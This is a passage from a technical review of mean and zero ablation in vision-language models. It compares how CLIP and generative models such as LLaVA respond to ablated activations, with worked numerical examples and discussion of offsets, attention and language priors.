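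Normalisation can partly offset the effect of an ablation, even without a backup component. Suppose a head writes (3, 0) for this input and (1, 0) on average, the rest of the network writes (3, 4), and the answer's score is the first coordinate after rescaling the sum to length 1. The intact sum is (6, 4), which gives a score of 0.83. Mean ablation changes the sum to (4, 4). Dividing by the old length would lower the score to 0.55, but the new sum is shorter, so dividing by its own length gives 0.71 and undoes more than half of the loss.

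Redundancy can be mistaken for self-repair. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score for "dog", and the score for "cat" is 2. Ablating one head leaves "dog" ahead at 3, although the other head's contribution has not changed. Under self-repair, the second head would have added nothing before the ablation and 3 afterwards. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring each head's contribution before and after the ablation.

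The experiments on generative VLMs in this section did not measure those contributions. The compensation between InternVL's two views of a picture looks like redundancy, since both were already in the input. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that blocking attention to an object in several consecutive layers hurt performance more than blocking it in single layers, particularly for classification. Later layers may repeat what earlier ones read, or they may read more when the earlier ones are blocked. The best hint of self-repair in a vision-language model still comes from CLIP, where accuracy partly recovered when later layers could respond to the ablation of neurons.

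The model can compensate for mean ablation more in a forward sweep than in a backward sweep. In a backward sweep, no later layer can get information from the image, so an unchanged answer must rely on what the text positions had already taken from it. In a forward sweep, all the later layers can still process the visual tokens. The early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B may therefore contribute to the intact model's answers even though the model does nearly as well when a mean replaces their outputs at the image positions.

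## How the two kinds of model read an ablated state

No published study appears to have read the same mean-ablated states through both a contrastive and a generative model. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closest in *VisualScratchpad*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder to rewrite each patch vector as a combination of a few "latents" that are easier to interpret. Their software lets a user set chosen latents to zero and then either question a generative VLM or run a CLIP-style classification. But all their published cases use LLaVA-NeXT, a generative model, and the ablation uses zero rather than the mean. Any comparison of the two kinds of model therefore rests on separate experiments and, for CLIP, on a short derivation.

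### A fixed offset for each class

Because there is no attention between CLIP's two encoders, as *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) points out, ablating part of the image encoder leaves every text vector unchanged. Write $\hat t$ for the text vector of class $t$ scaled to length 1, $K(I)$ for the sum of the terms that the researcher keeps, and $\bar c_S$ for the sum of the means that replace the ablated terms. Before division by the length of the image vector, the score after a direct-effect ablation is

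$$\tilde s_t(I) = \langle K(I), \hat t\,\rangle + \langle \bar c_S, \hat t\,\rangle$$

The first product varies with the image. The second is a fixed offset, one number per class and the same for every image. When CLIP chooses between classes $a$ and $b$, only the difference counts:

$$\tilde s_a(I) - \tilde s_b(I) = \langle K(I), \hat a - \hat b\,\rangle + \langle \bar c_S, \hat a - \hat b\,\rangle$$

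If the offset favours $a$ by 0.02, CLIP answers $b$ only if the kept terms favour $b$ by more than 0.02. Zero ablation removes the offset along with the image-specific part of the output.

In the following invented example, each pair gives the scores for (waterbird, landbird). The reference dataset is the two photographs, so the head's mean is (0.03, 0.05).

| Photograph | Kept terms | Head | Intact | Head at zero | Head at its mean |
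|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.20, 0.19) | (0.02, 0.06) | (0.22, 0.25): landbird | (0.20, 0.19): waterbird | (0.23, 0.24): landbird |
| B | (0.21, 0.18) | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.25, 0.22): waterbird | (0.21, 0.18): waterbird | (0.24, 0.23): waterbird |

Mean ablation shows that CLIP can label photograph A "landbird" without the head's image-specific output, although zero ablation alone would suggest that the head decides this label. On average, the kept terms favour "waterbird" by 0.02 and the head favours "landbird" by 0.02, so the two cancel in the intact model. Zeroing the head removes its contribution, and CLIP then calls both birds waterbirds. Mean ablation keeps the head's average contribution of 0.02 towards "landbird". In photograph A, this outweighs the kept terms, which favour "waterbird" by only 0.01, so the answer is still "landbird".

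In photograph B, the head gives both classes the same score, so it does not affect the intact model's choice. But mean ablation shrinks the margin from 0.03 to 0.01. The head usually favours "landbird", so an equal score is some evidence for a waterbird, and the ablation removes that evidence.

The offset depends on the reference dataset. If the head's mean over a different set of pictures were (0.05, 0.03), photograph A would score (0.25, 0.22) and be classified as a waterbird. The bias towards "landbird" that mean ablation could not remove from ViT-H-14 on Waterbirds is the same kind of constant offset.

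The derivation covers only direct effects. If the later layers run again after the ablation, as in the total-effect experiments on CLIP's neurons, they can respond to the same mean differently in different images, so the change in the class scores is no longer a fixed offset.

### No answer for "absent"

CLIP ranks whatever texts it is given. Even if a researcher replaced every term with its mean, CLIP would still score one class highest, the same one for every picture, so its output can't show that the evidence is missing.

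*What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021) describes a related experiment that changed the pixels instead of the activations, by covering objects in the picture. CLIP's preference was split between a caption about the objects and a caption about the scene, such as a kitchen, with the two shares adding up to 100%. When the researchers covered the objects, the share for the object caption rose. Covering them may have lowered the scene caption's score more than the object caption's, so the result doesn't show that CLIP still detected the objects.

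One could give CLIP a negated caption, such as "a room with no lamp", but the result would depend on how the text encoder handles "no". *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examines this in medical versions of CLIP. The researchers zeroed each of the text encoder's 96 heads in turn and measured how much an image's similarity to a negated prompt changed. This changes the text vector but not the image vector. A change in one similarity doesn't necessarily change a ranking, because the same head may affect the prompt without the negation just as much.

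Another option is to call the lamp absent if its score falls below a threshold. But mean ablation shifts each class's score by a different constant, so a threshold chosen on the intact model may no longer be right. It would need to be set again on ablated images.

### When the length of the image vector matters

Cosine similarity divides the score by the length of the ablated image vector $\tilde M(I)$:

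$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle K(I), \hat t\,\rangle + \langle \bar c_S, \hat t\,\rangle}{\|\tilde M(I)\|}$$

Classification compares one image with many texts. The length is the same for every text, so it cancels, but the offset matters because it differs between classes. Finding the right caption for an image works the same way.

The reverse is true when the model searches many images for the one that matches a caption. The offset adds the same amount to every numerator, but each image has its own length. Suppose two ablated images have numerators of 0.24 and 0.23 and lengths of 1.00 and 0.90. Dividing numerator by length gives similarities of 0.240 and 0.256, so the second image ranks first despite its smaller numerator.

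A head can therefore affect image retrieval even if its output is orthogonal to the caption's vector. Ablating the head leaves each image's dot product with the caption's vector unchanged but may shorten some image vectors more than others. In classification, a head whose output was orthogonal to all the class vectors would have no direct effect. A drop in image retrieval after ablation is thus weaker evidence that the head held information about the caption, unless the researcher also checks how the image vectors' lengths changed.

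### The mean image vector and the modality gap

The mean of CLIP's whole image representation is close to images in general and comparatively far from texts. In contrastive models, images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space, often two narrow cones, a separation called the modality gap. According to earlier work summarised in *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), the gap exists from random initialisation and persists because images contain more detail than their captions.

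Scale all image vectors to length 1, and let $\rho$ be the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen images. The mean vector $\mu$ then has length $\sqrt{\rho}$, and the average cosine similarity between an image $x$ and the mean is

$$\frac{E\langle x, \mu\rangle}{\|\mu\|} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If the average similarity $\rho$ between two images were 0.5, an image's average similarity to the mean would be 0.71. In a narrow cone, $\rho$ is high, so the mean lies near the middle of the images, and a typical image is closer to the mean than to another image. The mean is neither a blank image nor a sentence such as "there is nothing here".

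The similarities between the mean and the texts have a simple interpretation too. Because an inner product is linear,

$$\langle \mu, \hat t\,\rangle = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}\langle x', \hat t\,\rangle$$

so each class gets its average score over the reference dataset $D$. With its whole representation at the mean, CLIP would always choose the class with the highest average. In a mixed dataset, that could be a class whose text vector happens to lie closer to the image cone than the others. This default is the nearest thing in CLIP to a language prior, and a researcher can compute it exactly.

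Some researchers remove these constants before they compare vectors. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) subtracts a mean from CLIP's image vectors and from its text-based concept vectors, citing work by Liang and colleagues on the modality gap. If the vectors aren't rescaled afterwards, subtracting the mean text vector lowers all of an image's class scores by the same amount, so its label stays the same. Subtracting the mean image vector removes each class's average score, which can change the label.

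Centring also makes mean and zero ablation equivalent, because once every term averages zero, replacing a term with its mean is the same as replacing it with zeros. In the waterbird example, each class's score averages 0.235 over the two intact photographs. Centring the mean-ablated scores gives (−0.005, 0.005) for photograph A and (0.005, −0.005) for photograph B, so both labels stay correct.

### Why a generative model has no fixed offset

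Generative VLMs also have a gap between image and text representations. Shanbhag and colleagues report that the adapter's output is at first nearly orthogonal to the language model's word embeddings, and Neo and colleagues note that visual tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens. A mean visual token therefore keeps the general character of an image token, but the language model keeps processing it in every later layer.

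Attention alone is enough to rule out a fixed offset. Suppose that $n$ visual tokens take the mean value, which gives them all the key $\bar k$ and the value $\bar v$ (leaving out position encoding). For a text position with query $q$, the output of a head is

$$o = \frac{n\,e^{q\cdot \bar k}\,\bar v + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{kept}} e^{q\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{n\,e^{q\cdot \bar k} + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{kept}} e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

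where the sums run over all the kept positions, both image and text. The query depends on the question and on the words generated so far, so the weight on the mean tokens does too. Even if $\bar v$ were zero, the mean tokens would still take attention away from the others. The same replacement can thus have a different effect for every question, every picture and every word of the answer.

Shanbhag and colleagues observed this dependence in PaliGemma. They picked eight meaningful words from each image's caption and replaced the most similar visual tokens with those words. Attention to the replaced positions rose in early, middle and late layers. They argue that the language model has to process word tokens more than visual tokens, which are already rich in meaning when they reach it. The experiment shows that the kind of vector at a position affects how much attention the position receives,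 but it can't confirm their explanation, because word vectors also differ from visual ones in length and direction.

### Rebuilding the missing context

When only some visual tokens are ablated, the language model can make more use of the remaining ones than the intact run suggests. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using parts of animals and people, such as ears, hooves and tails. A patch of fur is hard to recognise as an ear unless the model can take the rest of the cat into account.

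Their dataset had 567 photographs with 2,840 labelled parts. At each layer of the language model, they decoded the vectors at a part's positions into words and noted the rank $r$ of the correct word in a vocabulary of size $|V|$. The score, which they call identifiability, is

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log |V|}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, rank 1 gives a score of 1 and rank 8 gives about 0.8. Each part takes the score of its highest-scoring patch.

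Takishita and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the part's patches from exchanging information with the rest of the picture in CLIP's encoder, the language model, or both.

| Attention blocked in | Identifiability of object parts |
|---|---|
| Neither | About 0.8 or higher on average |
| Language model only | Slightly lower |
| Encoder only | Lower, but much closer to the intact model than to the model with both blocked |
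| Both | Far lower, with little recovery in later layers |

The encoder normally supplies the context, and blocking attention in the language model changes little. When the encoder can't supply it, the language model largely does. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, it fully compensated for a block in the encoder's last six layers. Blocking the last 12 layers left a deficit, and blocking the last 18 left a larger one, almost as bad as blocking all 24. The first six layers evidently help little on their own, although the researchers interpret the same result as a sign that the language model can't replace early visual processing. Smaller models recovered less.

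The language model may do extra work when the encoder fails, or it may always do this work even though the intact model doesn't need it. The timing favours the first explanation. In the 13-billion-parameter model, identifiability rose in two steps, and both moved to later layers as the researchers blocked more of the encoder, which shows that the language model's processing had changed.

Mean ablation is a harsher test than knockout because it removes the part's own patches, which knockout leaves in place. The language model then has no local information to put into context and can only infer the cat's ear from the rest of the cat. The experiment measures which words a vector supports, not whether the model would use them in an answer. But it shows that information can reappear after an intervention, so testing only the encoder's output can overestimate what a generative model has lost.

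An ablated state can also contain cues that the intact model did not use. Lim and colleagues showed LLaVA-NeXT an optical illusion that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although latents for rabbits were also active. When they removed the duck latents and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit. An answer that changes after an ablation may therefore come from a second interpretation that was already in the encoder. Lim and colleagues made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the duck latents alone would have changed the answer.

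### How the question affects the answer

In an informal test, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs without one, and it answered "yes" every time. It also answered "yes" whenever the object in question was present, so its answers contained no information about the picture. When it had to choose between two objects, such as a lamp and a dog, it named the correct one in 75 of 78 trials by exact match.

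The model's internal activity did differ between the cases. Decoding the image positions into words gave a median rank of 16 for objects in the picture, 111 for absent objects that the question named, and 430 for absent objects that it did not name. The question came before the image in this test, so the image positions could attend to the object's name, which may explain why absent objects ranked higher when the question named them.

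The same evidence can lead to both results. Suppose the wording "Is there a lamp?" favours "yes" by 20 to 1, and the picture favours "no" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for "yes", so the answer is wrong. In a choice between a lamp and a dog, the preference for "yes" does not apply, and the 5 to 1 evidence against the lamp is enough for the right answer.

If a mean token removed all the visual evidence in the example, the odds for "yes" would rise from 4:1 to 20:1, and the answer would stay the same. A researcher who recorded only the answer would find no effect. When the object is present, the bias makes the answer look correct even though evidence has been lost. This may also be why yes/no questions failed less often than descriptions when Neo and colleagues replaced object tokens. The bias can't have determined every answer there, since many did change to "no". Comparing the model's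 odds before and after ablation would detect a loss of evidence even when the answer doesn't change.

A question can also contain a false claim about the picture, which some models repeat. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces this behaviour to particular attention heads. Ablating them reduced copying from the prompt by 94% on a colour task. It also raised LLaVA-OneVision's counting accuracy by 4.35% on prompts without any false claim. The share of attention going to the image rose in all three models tested, by up to 0.121 in one layer of LLaVA-OneVision. The information needed to count correctly must have been available before the ablation, but the model did not fully use it. The shift in attention could plausibly explain the improvement, though some other effect of the ablation could have caused both.

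A more specific question can help a model use what the encoder has detected. Lim and colleagues showed LLaVA-NeXT a cup on a mittened hand and asked whether the cup was on a surface or a hand. The model chose the surface, even though latents for knitted gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". That fits their explanation that the visual concept of gloves was poorly linked to the word "hand", but this was one picture with two options, and the longer wording may have just made the model more likely to choose the second option.

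### Answers without visual evidence

If the visual evidence is gone, the answer has to come from the question and the model's training. Shanbhag and colleagues infer that PaliGemma-3B falls back on these sources, based on an experiment in which they suppressed the attention heads that attended most to the image. A second model judged the results. Their description of the method doesn't specify what replaced the heads' output, so the experiment may not be comparable with mean ablation.

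| Heads suppressed | Captions judged accurate (%) | Answers judged accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 68 |
| 5 | 81 | 72 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 |
| 20 | 66 | 68 |

With 50 heads suppressed, the captions became generic. The wrong answers tended to be plausible guesses, such as a common kind of object instead of the one in the picture. Shanbhag and colleagues therefore conclude that the model falls back on language priors. This is a reasonable interpretation of the captions, which lost 17 points of accuracy, but they did not compare the result with suppressing random heads. The question results show no loss. Most experiments used 100 to 200 images, so each of these percentages has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, and 72% and 68% are barely distinguishable.

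Unchanged accuracy could mean that the model gets the image information through other heads, or that it never needed much of it for these questions. Running the model without an image would help decide. Call its accuracy in that condition $A_{\text{blind}}$. The share of the image's contribution that an ablation removes is then

$$\frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{blind}}}$$

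In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 54.54% of 2,017 ScienceQA questions with their images and 48.64% without them, a difference of 5.9 points. An ablation that lowered accuracy by 3 points from the with-image baseline would remove about half of the images' contribution, even though the drop looks small.

The relevant language prior for a blind baseline is that of the VLM itself, not that of the language model it came from. Kim and colleagues found that a VLM without an image behaves differently from its original language model. On text-only exam questions, Vicuna answered 53.87% correctly, while LLaVA-1.5, which builds on Vicuna, answered 39.77% correctly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.38% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.00%. The missing image may not explain the whole difference between Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5, because visual training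 also changed the weights of LLaVA's language model.

LLaVA was also badly overconfident on these questions. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.42. If overconfidence accounted for the whole gap, its average confidence would have been about 82% at 40% accuracy. High confidence after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the model still has the information.

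Kim and colleagues then tried filling the visual positions with zeros, repeated embeddings of a space or line break, random vectors, and the tokens of an all-white or all-black image. They did not test the mean visual token. Most of the substitutes made little difference compared with having no image, and some lowered accuracy and worsened calibration. The results suggest that empty positions alone don't explain LLaVA's weak performance on text-only questions, and that a filler with no relevant content can still hurt performance.

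A learned filler had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues trained a small module on 2,000 exam questions to produce visual vectors from each question, and LLaVA's accuracy rose from 39.77% to 62.23% with its own weights unchanged. They attribute the gain to meaningful "latent imagination". But 62.23% is well above Vicuna's score, so the module probably also learned something about the exam. A useful control would have been to train a single set of vectors on the same questions and use it for every question. This would show how much of the gain comes from tuning the input to the task, much as optimal ablation tunes a replacement to the model.

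Text can replace only part of an image's content. On 4,500 questions about pictures, LLaVA's accuracy was 88.29% with the original image and 72.30% with a detailed description in its place. Accuracy rose to 84.36% when an image generator produced a new picture from that description. The new picture could not contain more reliable information about the original than the description did, so part of the 16-point loss must come from giving the model text instead of an image.

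### Class token and patch vectors

An ablation result for CLIP does not transfer directly to LLaVA, even when the two share an encoder, because they use different outputs from it. CLIP scores the class token after the last of the encoder's 24 layers, while LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch vectors from the second-to-last layer.

A direct-effect ablation in CLIP changes only the sum at the class token, so it has no effect on LLaVA. LLaVA also doesn't use CLIP's last layer. The counting head that Gandelsman and colleagues identified, L23H10, is in the last layer of a ViT-L-14 trained on different data, and LLaVA would not use a head in that position. Heads in earlier layers do write to the patch positions that LLaVA uses, but TextSpan derives their labels from what they write at the class token. The same head may do something different at a patch, because it computes its attention weights from that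 patch's own vector.

Replacing LLaVA's visual tokens does not show what CLIP uses, because the replacement happens after the encoder has finished and so does not change CLIP's class token.

Takishita and colleagues compared what CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-13B can extract from the same kind of encoder. To focus CLIP on one part of an object, they let the class token attend to the whole picture up to layer 22 and then only to the patches of that part. They put each vocabulary word into the template "A photo of {token}" and ranked the words by similarity to the class token. CLIP identified object parts far less well than LLaVA, and they think its text encoder is the more likely cause. But the comparison also switches from patch vectors to the class token, so it can't show whether the text encoder is responsible.

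Li and colleagues varied these factors separately. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data and on difficult wrong captions helped little, but scoring the patch vectors instead of the class token did help. They also converted generative VLMs into contrastive encoders, which still outperformed CLIP when scored by cosine similarity. So the ability to use detailed visual information doesn't depend on generating a text answer.

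A contrastive model that scores patches need not have fixed offsets either. Suppose that it gives patch vector $v_i$ a weight $w_i(t)$ that depends on how well the patches match the text. If the patches in a set $R$ are replaced with their mean $\bar v$, the score becomes

$$\tilde s_t = \sum_{i\notin R} w_i(t)\,\langle v_i,\hat t\,\rangle + \Big(\sum_{i\in R} w_i(t)\Big)\langle \bar v,\hat t\,\rangle$$

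The weight on the mean now depends on the text and, if the weights must sum to 1, on the remaining patches. So CLIP's fixed offset comes from summing terms at the class token, not from contrastive training itself.

A direct comparison would have to ablate activations in the layers that both models share. A researcher could replace an object's patch activations with their mean in a middle layer of CLIP's encoder, rerun the remaining layers, and give the resulting class token to CLIP and the patch vectors to LLaVA. Both models should choose between the same two objects, since a yes/no question would add a bias that CLIP doesn't have. Both should also be scored without ablation, because *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) reports that generative models do worse than CLIP when the answer has to come from a fixed set of labels. If CLIP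 then failed where LLaVA succeeded, and LLaVA failed without the image, the patch vectors would still contain information about the object that CLIP could not get from the class token.
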